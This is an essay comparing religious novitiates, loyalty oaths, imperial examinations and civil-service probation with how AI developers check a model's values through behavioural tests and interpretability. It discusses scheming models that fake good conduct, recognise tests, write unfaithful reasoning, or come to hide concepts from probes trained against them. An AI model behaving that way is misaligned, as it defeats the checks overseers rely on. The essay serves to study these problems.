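# Checking inherited values: human institutions that judge by conduct, and AI models whose insides can be examined

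## What it takes to check that values were handed on

Institutions that outlive their members need newcomers who will carry on their values as well as their work. A monastery wants monks who pray when no superior is watching, a civil service wants officials who would refuse a bribe, and an intelligence agency wants analysts who can keep a secret from a friend. Nobody can look into a candidate's mind, so these institutions watch, question and test. Companies that build artificial intelligence face a related decision each time they train a model, because they want it to keep certain habits, such as honesty. Older models increasingly help to make the newer ones. Unlike an abbot, a developer has the whole model stored on a computer and can examine any part of it, though researchers disagree about how much that access helps.

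In the sixth century, Benedict of Nursia wrote a procedure for admitting monks that is among the oldest still in use. Under chapter 58 of his Rule, an applicant must keep knocking for four or five days and put up with harsh treatment at the door. He then lives with the novices while a senior monk watches "whether he really seeketh God". Over the next twelve months the community reads him the entire Rule three times, and he remains free to go. If he stays, he promises obedience in front of everyone and lays the written promise on the altar, after which he may no longer leave.

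Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, faces a decision like the abbot's when it assesses a new model. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that a severe, hidden and pervasive fault in the motives of its new models is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier Anthropic models, on how the company trained the new ones, and on an assessment of their "alignment", meaning how well their aims match what their developers intend. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes. An abbot has mostly similar evidence about a novice, since he knows how earlier novices turned out, what formation this one has had and how the novice behaves when a senior is watching.

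### Values, conduct and inspection

Here, a value is a stable tendency to choose one way rather than another, including in new situations and when nobody is watching. This definition deliberately leaves open whether a model feels or believes anything, so it applies to both people and models. A successor is a newcomer who takes over a role, or a new model that developers train partly with the help of an earlier one. A behavioural check is a judgement about values based on what a person or model says and does, while inspection is a judgement based on the internal workings of a mind or model. Inspection requires what engineers call white-box access. Someone with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs.

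An inspector of AI models works with numbers. A model like those behind today's chatbots is a network of simulated neurons, and a modern one has millions of neurons and trillions of connections between them, according to a primer on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which is set during training and stays the same from one question to the next. Together, the weights determine how the model responds to any input. When a user types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and passes them through the network, producing temporary numbers called activations, which differ with each question. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what the weights and activations mean.

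The linear probe, one of the field's simplest tools, illustrates what inspection involves. In the blog's toy example, a network has three neurons. A researcher feeds it many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35), which she treats as a direction. She can then compare later activations with that direction by taking the cosine of the angle between them. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) would give a cosine of about 0.99, so the network is probably processing something about cats, while (0, 0.9, 0.1) would give about 0.04, so it probably isn't. The procedure is the same in real networks, which have thousands of dimensions.

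A probe of this sort finds a concept that is active at one moment, but a value is a tendency that may be inactive until some situation triggers it. Inferring the tendency from the active concept is a large part of the difficulty.

### Why conduct leaves the question open

Two novices may enter a monastery for different reasons, one seeking God and the other seeking regular meals and a safe roof. Both rise for the night office and obey the senior for a year. As long as the second novice believes he must obey to stay, his conduct will match the first's, and no one can tell them apart by watching, however long they watch. Philosophers would say that the evidence underdetermines the conclusion, since two incompatible explanations fit it equally well.

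Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the odds that a candidate is sincere after a check equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio: the probability that a sincere candidate would behave this way, divided by the probability that a pretender would. Suppose that 90 of every 100 applicants to a monastery are sincere. If all ten pretenders imitate the sincere perfectly, the ratio is 1, and the abbot should be 90% confident in a man who finishes the year, the same as when the man arrived. If three of the pretenders slip or give up, 90 of the 97 who finish are sincere, and his confidence should rise to about 93%. So a behavioural check is informative only to the extent that pretenders act differently from sincere candidates while it lasts. A long, unpleasant probation helps because it makes pretending burdensome. It is unclear whether behaving well under test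 places any comparable burden on a model.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has worked out the AI version of this problem in most detail, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He starts from the situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed, which he calls dangerous inputs. Because nobody can safely test a model in those situations, developers have to infer what it would do from its conduct in safe ones, and if they infer wrongly they may get no second attempt. Carlsmith doesn't think such inferences are hopeless in themselves. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. The inference is harder with AI because evaluators may misjudge complicated behaviour, some situations can't be tested, the model may be trying to mislead its testers, and its internal processing is largely opaque to them.

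He divides the task into four steps:

1. Get the model to follow instructions on safe inputs, with accurate ways of telling whether it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking on those inputs.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from some safe situations to others, until a prediction about the dangerous ones is justified.
4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour.

Carlsmith rates faking as the hardest problem. He calls the worrying kind of AI a schemer, meaning one that behaves well as part of a strategy for gaining power. Schemers try to act just like AIs with safe motives, so a competent one that understands its situation will pass tests of conduct. Developers can stage a fake opportunity to misbehave, but a capable model may see through it and wait for a real one. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether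 or not the model states it.

Carlsmith sorts the available tools into "behavioral science", which treats the model as opaque and studies its conduct, and "transparency tools", which give some view of its reasoning or motives. He observes that we rely almost entirely on the behavioural kind to understand people. Psychologists have no very useful direct-to-brain lie detector, and their knowledge of the brain's mechanisms does little to help them predict high-level motives. Experiments on people are also slow, expensive and limited by ethics and law. A developer, by contrast, can put a model through an enormous number of situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after every change to its training. Carlsmith imagines a button that prints a summary of how the model behaves in every situation that is safe to test.

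More and better behavioural testing is already an advantage over the abbot, and it would remain one even if interpretability failed completely. Anyone who claims that AI values are easier to check should therefore say whether they mean easier by testing behaviour or by inspecting the model's insides.

Carlsmith also distinguishes two standards for trusting an AI with some dangerous power. A developer could aim to trust it at least as much as people would trust a comparably capable human, or could aim for confidence that is adequate in absolute terms. He thinks the human standard may not be very hard to reach, since AIs may soon be tested far more than any human candidate is. But he holds that the absolute standard is the one that matters, and he is much less confident that testing conduct will be enough to meet it.

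The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is a borderline case between the two kinds of tool. Carlsmith counts it towards transparency but warns that it is often unfaithful, meaning that the written steps don't reflect what produced the answer. Under the definitions given earlier, it is part of the model's output, so a judgement based on it is a behavioural check.

### How one generation of models shapes the next

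A new model learns partly from older models, as a novice learns from older monks. Developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. They also use earlier models as graders, which score a new model's answers so that training can push it towards the answers that score well. And they have earlier models write code and run experiments for the research that produces the next one.

The graders affect values most directly. Carlsmith describes a chain in which developers use the most recent generation they trust to evaluate a slightly more capable successor, perhaps running many copies of the older model to make up for the gap in capability. The method depends on the trust being deserved and the gap staying small. If the grader rewards lies or cheating that it can't detect, training may give the successor the wrong motives, though Carlsmith considers it an open question how often such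 small faults would grow into dangerous ones.

AI's role in research has expanded quickly, at least by developers' own figures. On a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By June 2026 Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, and human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's September figure for the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26%, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

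METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as when unassisted. That estimate deserves little weight because it came from informal polls and interviews, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

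People still direct the work. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). How close AI has come to that point is in dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this judgement on models it expected to build. A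 day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Anthropic has responded partly with waiting periods. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen security and alignment. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), it has also introduced a 14-day "cooling-off period" after training, during which it doesn't use a new model to speed up further development, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days between generations. Benedict asked for a year, but the periods are hard to compare because a novice lives through his probation one day at a time, while a developer can run thousands of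 tests at once. Both give examiners time to find problems before a new monk or model can influence later ones.

### The argument for an AI advantage

The case for thinking that developers can check inherited values in a way closed to human institutions has four premises:

1. Developers have complete access to a model's weights.
2. The weights encode the model's values in some identifiable form.
3. Tools can read that form reliably.
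4. What the tools read predicts the model's later conduct.

If all four hold, a developer could learn what a successor values without waiting to see how it behaves, and a calculating candidate could not hide its values.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers have complete access to a model's insides. *On optimism for interpretability*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, says that whatever happens inside a model is "fully observable if we just knew how to look". Most of the difficulty lies in knowing how to look. Access is also limited to whoever holds the weights. Outsiders see only what the developer lets them see, whereas the abbot's community lives alongside the novice it is judging. Anthropic is moving its most sensitive models onto tightly restricted computers to prevent theft of the weights, and McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions make METR's work harder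 for others to check.

A model's weights determine how it responds to any input, so they almost trivially encode its values in some form. The harder question is whether those values are identifiable in the weights. Honesty might correspond to a compact pattern that researchers can find and name, or it might result from millions of small effects with no clear boundary. Researchers still dispute whether a value has a location in a network at all.

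Most of the practical work lies in reading a model's insides reliably, and results so far are mixed. Early researchers tried to match each neuron to one concept and failed. Later methods looked for combinations of neurons instead, but Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that using the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. Carlsmith adds that reading may be impossible in principle if a very capable model thinks in concepts no human can follow. Training can also make a probe unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever the probe detects a concept, the model may come to represent that concept in a way the probe doesn't detect. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes training on a detection method from validating with it, which means using it only to check whether training worked.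 He thinks both can select for better-hidden faults, but that training on the detector is much more likely to do so, and faster.

The link between what inspectors find inside a model and how it later behaves deserves more attention than it has had. A clear internal representation of honesty doesn't show that a model is honest, because the model needs one just to understand the word and can know what honesty is without caring about it. Inspectors could also mistake a strange motive for a dangerous one. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay published shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that strange and inhuman motives could still produce safe conduct. He compares image classifiers, which make errors no person would make but can still be reliable enough for real use. He thinks it matters most that the model rejects opportunities to go rogue,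 and its reasons need not resemble a person's. If he is right, how human a motive looks does not by itself show whether it is safe. Inspectors still need evidence that connects what they find inside a model to its behaviour, and most of that evidence comes from watching the behaviour.

The last two premises can be partly true. A tool that catches half of all pretenders and rarely accuses the sincere would still be worth having, because by Bayes' theorem its results would change the odds of sincerity where conduct alone could not.

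### Four questions for any check

Anyone who relies on Benedict's year of probation or on a scan of a model's activations can ask the same four questions about it, though the two checks look too different to compare directly.

Examiners differ in the evidence they have. A senior monk has a year of daily observation. A security officer may have a file, an interview and a polygraph chart. An AI auditor may have only transcripts, or the model's weights as well.

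A false pass occurs when a candidate who lacks the value satisfies the check anyway. Whether this can happen depends on how much candidates know about the check, what they stand to gain by passing, and whether they can control what examiners measure. Most people, for example, can control their words more easily than their pulse.

Testing whether a check works requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which candidates have the value. Human institutions rarely get it. An abbot may learn years later that a monk was never sincere, but if an insincere monk never gives himself away, the abbot will keep counting him as a success. AI developers can create ground truth by deliberately training a hidden aim into a model and then asking auditors to find it, although a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

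**What can examiners infer about later conduct when the successor has more power?** People pass probation as juniors and later become abbots, judges and heads of agencies. Models gain new tools and permissions after release, and the next generation is usually more capable. Carlsmith imagines giving a kind and honest acquaintance the chance to kill him and take his money, either as they are now or after a drug has greatly raised their intelligence. He would much rather rely on his judgement of their character in the first case, because a jump in ability may change the character he thought he knew. He therefore wants developers to raise a model's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, and to test it again thoroughly before it gets any.

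## The religious novitiate and the taking of vows

Catholic religious orders still admit new members in the sequence Benedict laid down, with a difficult entry, a long trial and a promise that is hard to take back. In *The Instruction for Receiving Brothers*, a Saint Meinrad Archabbey translation of his text published by the Indiana library network PALNI, the novice hears the whole Rule after two months, again six months later, and a last time four months after that. At the first reading, someone tells him to enter if he can keep this law and to leave freely if he can't. The senior who watches him checks whether he is serious about common prayer, obedience and taking criticism, and makes sure he hears everything that is hard about the life.

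If the community asked an applicant whether he was patient, it would learn only what he chose to answer. By keeping him at the door for several days, it sees how he takes ill treatment from people who have promised him nothing. During his year in the novitiate, it sees how he behaves when he is tired, bored or under correction. The three readings test whether he still wants the life as he comes to know it better, and each gives a man who came on impulse a good moment to leave. Many unsuited men will leave on their own, so the community never has to judge them.

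Benedict asks for the largest sacrifices last. The novice keeps his property and his own clothes until he makes his promise. He then gives the property to the poor or to the monastery and changes into the monastery's clothes. The monks store his old clothes so that they can send him out in them if he ever leaves, but they would keep his written promise.

### The present law

The Council of Trent, in the sixteenth century, was the first to require a year's novitiate of all religious, according to the encyclopedia article *Novitiate, Canon Law of*. Under the Vatican's current *Code of Canon Law*, a novice must be at least 17 and spend twelve months in the novitiate community. The novice must make up any absence of more than fifteen days, and an absence of more than three months voids the novitiate. During the required year, novices may not take on studies or duties that don't directly serve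 their formation. Observers therefore see nearly everything the novice does for a year, while a visitor would see only the days the novice had prepared for.

The novitiate can last at most two years, but a superior who still has doubts at the end can extend it by up to six months. A novice who passes takes temporary vows for three to six years, and the superior can extend this period to nine. The member can take perpetual vows only after that, and must be at least 21. The whole process takes at least about four years, and can take more than eleven if superiors use every extension.

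Temporary vows let a community observe a member in conditions the novitiate can't provide. The member has already been admitted, no longer has the novice director's daily attention and has begun ordinary work, so someone who behaved well only to get in has less reason to keep it up. Some incentive remains, because the superior can still refuse perpetual vows for just causes after hearing the advisory council.

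The director of novices, who must be a member under perpetual vows, forms and tests the novices with any assistants. A superior, with a vote of the council, then decides whether to admit them to vows. Before admission to the novitiate, superiors may use experts to verify a candidate's health, character and maturity, and may seek further information under secrecy. But the canons on admission, novitiate and profession contain no rule on how or how often the director must report, and leave this to each institute's own law. A superior who hardly knows the novices may therefore decide largely on one colleague's impressions.

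The burden of proof reverses once the member takes perpetual vows. Before that, a superior can postpone the vows because of a doubt, or refuse them for just causes. Afterwards, apart from some offences that the law names separately, an institute can expel a member only for causes that are "grave, external, imputable, and juridically proven", after written warnings and a chance to reply. Suspicion about the member's inner state is no longer grounds for expulsion, so it is very hard for the community to act later on anything it missed during the trial.

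### The Jesuit tests

The Society of Jesus, or Jesuits, an order that Ignatius of Loyola founded and the pope approved in 1540, divided Benedict's single trial into several. Like Benedict, Ignatius tells novices about the life before they commit themselves, and they review the Jesuit rules every six months. However, the *First and General Examen*, the document that examiners put to applicants, opens with five matters that bar entry, among them homicide and earlier membership of another religious order, and examiners are not to reveal that these are bars until they know the truth, because a candidate who knew might conceal it.

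Six tests follow, which the order calls "experiences". For most of them the candidate has to produce testimony from someone who saw him.

| Test | Who reports on the candidate | What an interview would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A month of the Spiritual Exercises, a programme of prayer and self-examination | The person who guided him | How he examines himself over weeks |
| A month serving in hospitals | The hospital's directors | How he treats people who can do nothing for him |
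| A month's pilgrimage without money, begging | Dependable people at or near the farthest point | What he does far from any superior |
| Menial work in the house | The people he lives with | Whether he accepts a loss of status |
| Teaching doctrine to children and uneducated people | The household and the local people | Whether he is patient with slow learners |
| Preaching or hearing confessions | People in the places where he worked | Whether he is sound when others rely on him |

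A priest who helps in the kitchen has to obey a lay cook, and the *Examen* advises the cook to give him orders rather than polite requests. A man who obeys only important people will find this hard.

The pilgrimage comes closest to testing what a person does when nobody is watching, which is part of the definition of a value. But the pilgrim knows that he must bring back a testimonial and has some choice over whom to ask, so he may behave well only where it will be noticed. Ignatius partly foresaw this. If a testimonial is missing, the superiors must investigate the reason "with great diligence", and they may collect other reports.

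The order has since changed many details but kept the idea. According to *Part III* of the Jesuits' modern Complementary Norms, the tests must put novices in circumstances where they "give evidence of what they really are". The novitiate lasts two full years, and the Norms encourage superiors to devise new tests that serve the purpose today. Final vows come after at least ten years in the Society. Under the *Examen*, superiors also ask a man the original questions again after he has finished his studies. This is a better design than a single test at entry, because they can compare his answers with his earlier ones and detect any change.

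### The account of conscience

Ignatius also wanted superiors to know things they could not learn from testimonials. Under the *Examen*, a candidate must disclose his conscience to the superior, or to someone the superior appoints, covering his whole past life or at least the essential parts, and hiding nothing. He repeats this about every six months until his final vows, and then at least once a year. The stated reason is that Jesuits may be sent anywhere in the world, so a superior needs to know each man's "inclinations and motions", including the sins he is drawn to, to avoid putting him in dangers he can't withstand.

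No other institution in this comparison has come closer to inspection by purely human means, because the superior asks about motives and temptations that may never have shown in conduct. But the person is still describing himself, and he may withhold things or be honestly mistaken about his own motives. So this remains a behavioural check, like reading an AI model's written-out reasoning. It improves on an ordinary interview because it is repeated and the two people trust each other.

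That trust is easy to abuse. A superior who assigns a member's work and has a say in whether he may stay gains great power if he also learns the member's secrets. Other orders copied the Jesuit practice, and complaints of abuse grew until Pope Leo XIII intervened in 1890. His decree annulled such rules in women's institutes and in men's institutes made up of laymen, according to the Catholic Encyclopedia at New Advent. Lamont, a severe critic of the practice, reports that the 1917 Code extended the ban to all religious and that Pope Pius XI let the Jesuits keep their custom by special decree. The present Code forbids superiors to induce members "in any way" to disclose their conscience, though members may do so on their own initiative. Superiors also may not hear members' confessions unless the members ask. These rules protect members' inner lives from their superiors, even though they leave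 the superiors less well informed.

The Jesuit exception is still in force, in a milder form than Ignatius wrote. *Part VI* of the Complementary Norms expects every member to give the account, but doesn't oblige him to under pain of sin, and it forbids anyone to reveal the contents without his express consent. *Sense and purpose of a privilege regarding canon 630*, a Spanish article on the exception, explains that a Jesuit superior must keep the disclosure secret but may act on it. In most other orders, a superior may not repeat such a disclosure or use it in governing unless the member agrees, so the most intimate evidence about a member can't lawfully enter the decision about him without his consent.

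Compulsory disclosure would probably have made some of that evidence unreliable anyway. Someone who must confess his doubts to the person deciding his future has a strong reason to confess only the small ones. Voluntary disclosure is also biased, because members with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

### What costly demands can filter out

The standard explanation of why hardship reveals values comes from the economist Laurence Iannaccone's *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992). A religious community produces fellowship, worship and mutual aid that members enjoy together, and a half-hearted member can enjoy them while contributing little. Seemingly wasteful demands, such as strange clothes, dietary rules and giving up outside pleasures, can drive such people away. The committed members may end up better off despite these sacrifices, because everyone who remains contributes.

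A demand on applicants separates the sincere from the pretenders when its burden is greater than what membership is worth to a pretender but less than what it is worth to a sincere applicant. Suppose membership is worth 10 units to a sincere applicant and 6 to one who mainly wants a roof and regular meals. If the burden of joining is 4 units, both will join. If it is 8, only the sincere applicant will, and at 12 neither will. The demand fails to separate them if the pretender wants something the community offers, such as status or access to vulnerable people, as badly as the sincere applicant wants God, so hardship filters out weak motives more reliably than bad ones.

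Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested a closely related theory in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). They gathered historical records on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States and counted the burdensome requirements each imposed, such as giving up certain foods, alcohol or tobacco, following a dress code or limiting contact with outsiders. They measured cooperation by how long the commune survived, since a commune whose members won't work together soon collapses. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many of these requirements as secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number made no detectable difference among secular communes.

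Hardship did not help socialist communes as much as religious ones, which suggests that it does not work only by driving off the uncommitted. Sosis has suggested that demands work best when members regard them as sacred, so that nobody asks whether giving up tobacco is worth the trouble. Members of a secular group can argue about each rule on its merits, and they will reject many of them. On this evidence, a civil service has little reason to expect that harsher probation would make its officials more loyal.

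The study measured whether communes survived, which doesn't show whether any particular member who made the required sacrifices was sincere. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a commune that lasts has more time to add rules and leaves more records for historians to count. Still, the study is one of the few attempts to compare tests that require sacrifice with an outcome, and its results only partly matched the theory's predictions.

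### Screening people and changing them

In Iannaccone's theory, a rule that drives some people away by cutting members off from outside pleasures also changes those who stay, leading them to put more of their time into the community. Religious orders intend this change. The commentary in the Erie Benedictines' *The Procedure for Receiving Members* (2026) describes the spiritual life as a complete reordering of values and priorities, and under canon law the novitiate is meant both to form the novices' minds and hearts and to test their intention and suitability.

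The *Examen* has a procedure for a man who lacks the right values but wants them. Examiners ask each candidate whether he desires to suffer insults for Christ's sake. If he admits that he doesn't, they ask whether he wants to have that desire, and whether he is ready to bear insults patiently if they come. The order does more than screen candidates, so his first answer does not rule him out.

The difference affects what an abbot can conclude from a successful year. In the earlier example, three of the ten pretenders among 100 applicants dropped out, which left about 93% of the finishers sincere. If living the life also converts three of the seven remaining pretenders, the figure rises to 93 of 97, or about 96%. But the teaching might instead show the three weaker pretenders how a good novice talks and prays, in which case all 100 finish and the figure stays at 90%. An abbot can't easily tell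 which has happened, because a converted pretender and a well-coached one behave alike.

The same director forms the novices and tests them, and so has some stake in believing that the year of formation worked. AI developers have the same difficulty when they judge a model by tests that resemble its training.

### What psychological tests missed

The Catholic Church learned that it had wrongly judged some men fit for the priesthood only after they had abused children. A 2004 report by the John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York, which the US bishops had commissioned, found that 4,392 priests had faced allegations of sexually abusing minors between 1950 and 2002, about 4% of the priests who served in those years. Most were diocesan priests, who train in a seminary and don't pass through a novitiate, but seminarians also live together under observation for years.

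The college's second study, *The Causes and Context of Sexual Abuse of Minors by Catholic Priests in the United States, 1950–2010* (2011), examined, among other things, whether anything about the abusers could have identified them. Priests in treatment for abusing minors did not differ significantly on personality or intelligence tests from priests in treatment for other problems. Fewer than 5% of the accused priests showed behaviour consistent with paedophilia in the clinical sense. The abusers more often lacked close friendships and had trouble with intimacy, but many priests who never harmed anyone have the same difficulties.

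These data are limited evidence of how well a test would work at admission. The men took the tests in treatment, often long after ordination, and the comparison group was also in difficulty, which may have hidden differences between the abusers and priests in general. But because few seminarians later abuse, screening would be hard even with a much better test. Suppose a test flagged half of all future abusers and only 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 seminarians, 40 of whom would later abuse, it would flag 20 future abusers and 96 other men. About five in six of the men it flagged would be innocent, and half of the future abusers would pass.

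The researchers also doubted that there was much to find at entry. Many of the men began to abuse years after ordination, at times of stress and isolation, and the researchers concluded that personal vulnerabilities combined with pressure and opportunity to raise the risk. If that is right, perfect knowledge of a seminarian's mind at 22 might have revealed a vulnerability but no settled intention to abuse. An AI model's weights don't change with age or stress, though the model can still face situations after release that nobody tested beforehand.

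The study also found that priests who later abused were less likely to have taken part in "human formation", the part of seminary training that deals with emotional maturity and relationships. This is some evidence for changing people rather than screening them, but it isn't strong. Seminaries expanded this training during the same decades in which abuse declined, and the decline has several possible causes, so later classes may differ from earlier ones in many ways besides their training.

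### The four questions applied to the novitiate

Religious superiors have more evidence about a newcomer than almost any other human examiner. They live with the newcomer for years, receive reports from outsiders and, among the Jesuits, hear the member's own account of his inner state. But all of this evidence is conduct or testimony rather than direct inspection, and much of the testimony comes from a person who knows why they are asking.

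False passes arise in at least two ways. A novice can pretend to be suited to religious life, which is easier if the community offers something he wants badly and he can tell what his superiors hope to see. Or he can be sincere when he takes his vows and change afterwards. Hard entry and long probation guard mainly against pretence. The Code's only safeguards against later change are continued formation, visits by superiors and the rules on dismissal.

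Communities get little evidence of whether they judged novices correctly. They learn of some mistaken admissions when a member leaves, disobeys openly or causes a scandal, but almost never of mistaken rejections, because a novice sent home has no chance to show that he would have made a good monk. A director could therefore reject many good candidates for years and see nothing to correct, because the ones he admitted had mostly turned out well.

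Canon law has separate safeguards against the misuse of power. A member may not become a superior until a suitable time after perpetual vows, superiors normally serve for a limited term, and higher authority can remove them earlier. Ignatius went further by making the bond unequal. Under the *Examen*, lay brothers and many priests bind themselves to the Society for life, but the Society may still dismiss them if they do more harm than good. He defended this by arguing that one man is more likely to fail than the whole order. Both rules leave open how a person will use authority after the novitiate.

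## Oaths, examinations and probation in public office

A monastery can live with its candidates for years before deciding whether to admit them. A state that needs thousands of judges, tax collectors and clerks can't observe each one for that long, so governments have relied on quicker checks: a sworn promise, a written examination, or a trial period in the job.

### Swearing loyalty

When Elizabeth I came to the English throne in 1558, she inherited officials and clergy who had served her Catholic half-sister Mary. *Elisabeth I's Act of Supremacy*, passed the next year, required every judge, mayor and other officer, and anyone else who drew the queen's wages, to swear on the Gospels and "in my conscience" that she was the only supreme governor of the realm in both spiritual and temporal matters. All but one of the bishops lost their posts over the oath, as did about a hundred fellows of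 Oxford colleges. From 1562, refusing it could be treason.

Most parish priests took the oath, though many had been saying the Latin Mass a few months earlier. Some had presumably accepted the change, some expected it not to last, and some needed the income. They all spoke the same words, so the Crown couldn't tell from the oath why any of them had sworn it.

After a group of Catholics tried to blow up James I and his Parliament in 1605, the English Parliament introduced a much more detailed oath, the *Oath of Allegiance* of 1606. The swearer denied that the pope could depose the king or release his subjects from their obedience, and rejected as "impious and heretical" the doctrine that subjects may depose or murder a ruler whom the pope has excommunicated. He also swore that nobody could absolve him of the oath, and that he took its words in their plain sense, "without any equivocation or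 mental evasion or secret reservation".

The last clause responded to a real practice. Some Catholic theologians taught that a man questioned by an unjust authority could mislead it without lying. He could equivocate, using a phrase with two meanings and letting the questioner pick the wrong one, or he could make a mental reservation, finishing the sentence silently. If an officer asked a priest whether he was one, he could answer "no" and add in his head "not one who is bound to tell you". Henry Garnet, the head of the Jesuits in England, had written a treatise defending such answers, and prosecutors used it against him at his trial in the spring of 1606.

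The clause against equivocation was aimed at people who would never lie under oath but didn't count a silent reservation as a lie. Once they had to deny making any reservation, most of them could no longer swear with a clear conscience. The clause about absolution worked similarly on someone who meant the oath when he took it but expected the pope to release him later. Neither clause could stop a determined liar, who would swear falsely whatever the wording.

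So the oath is hardest on people with scruples. A cynic can swear a false oath with almost no hardship, though a hard novitiate would be difficult even for him. Someone who believes that God punishes perjury may give up his career rather than swear falsely.

An oath can also exclude loyal people. In 1603 some English priests gave Elizabeth a written protestation of loyalty that denied the pope any power to depose her, according to the Catholic Encyclopedia at New Advent. Earlier Catholic loyalists had denied only that Pius V's sentence against her was valid. Such a Catholic might have had no wish to harm James I and still have been unable to call the general doctrine of deposition heretical, as the 1606 oath required.

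Suppose a king has 100 officials, of whom 90 are loyal and ten would betray him. When he requires an oath, four of the disloyal refuse to lie under oath, and five of the loyal can't accept the wording. That leaves 91 who swear, 85 of them loyal, so the loyal share rises from 90% to about 93%. But the king has lost five loyal officials, and the six disloyal ones who remain are those willing to lie under oath, so any later check that depends on their word will be less useful against them.

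The Crown had little chance to find out how well the oath worked. It could see that the oath had failed when a sworn man joined a plot, but because it treated refusal as disloyalty, it never saw how many refusers would have served it well. The oath also did not show how a man would behave with more power, because a minor officer and a judge swore the same words.

Oaths survive partly because they have other uses, such as making the duty explicit and preventing officials from claiming they didn't know about it. Federal employees in the United States still swear that they take on the obligation "without any mental reservation or purpose of evasion".

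### Examining candidates on the classics

China selected many of its officials by written examination, with interruptions, from around the start of the seventh century until 1905. From the fourteenth century, the core of the syllabus was the Four Books, Confucian texts about good conduct and good government, read with the commentaries of the philosopher Zhu Xi. Supporters of the system hoped that a man who had studied the sages' teaching on benevolence and duty since boyhood would govern by it.

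The Han dynasty had earlier tried to select for conduct more directly, by having local officials recommend men who were "filial and incorrupt", but powerful families could use this system to promote each other's sons. To prevent favouritism in the Song dynasty (960–1279) examinations, clerks covered the candidates' names and recopied the scripts so that no examiner could recognise the handwriting. This made the marking fairer but removed nearly all evidence of how a candidate lived.

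Chinese critics complained for centuries that examination candidates learned the texts without living by them. In the twelfth century Zhu Xi objected that students read the classics to pass and not to improve themselves. After his death the state made his commentaries the standard interpretation, and generations of candidates memorised them to pass. In the sixteenth century the philosopher Wang Yangming argued that someone who can talk about filial duty but doesn't practise it doesn't yet know what it is. By then candidates were writing "eight-legged" essays, a rigid form in which they had to speak in the voice of Confucius or another sage. Wu Jingzi's eighteenth-century novel *The Scholars* satirises men who had mastered such essays and cared mainly about rank and money.

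Around 1070, when the court was debating whether to select officials more for virtue and less for literary skill, the poet and official Su Shi warned that candidates would put on a show of whatever virtue the ruler rewarded. If the ruler chose men for filial piety, the bold would cut flesh from their own thighs to feed sick parents, and the timid would move into huts beside their parents' graves. If he chose men for frugality, they would turn up in broken carts and shabby clothes. His point was that rewarding visible virtue makes it worthless as evidence. An examination in literature at least measures an ability that candidates can't easily fake.

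He also pointed out that many distinguished ministers had come up through the examinations. That argument is weaker, because nobody knew how the men who failed would have governed.

Both sides relied on a difference between knowing a value and holding it. A person knows a value if he can say what it requires in a given case, and holds it if he tends to choose that way, even when nobody is watching. The examinations tested whether candidates knew the values. This had some use, because a magistrate who can't work out what fairness requires will be fair only by luck, but a clever cynic can pass as easily as a good man. Wang Yangming would have refused to call the cynic's learning knowledge, but an examiner still couldn't tell the two men apart from their essays.

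The difference mattered because power came soon after the examination. A successful candidate could be put in charge of a county, where he was both judge and tax collector. The government assessed officials in office and dismissed some, which gave it a partial record of its mistakes. Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, it also limited the damage a bad official could do by barring officials from serving in their home provinces and moving them to a new post every few years.

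### A trial year in the job

Modern civil services commonly add a trial period to their examinations or interviews. In the US federal government, people who enter the "competitive service", which recruits by open competition, are on probation for one year, according to *Federal Workforce* (2015), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. People who enter by other routes often have a two-year trial. During probation, an agency can dismiss someone with a written notice that gives the date of removal and the agency's conclusions about the person's inadequacies. In most cases the person can't appeal.

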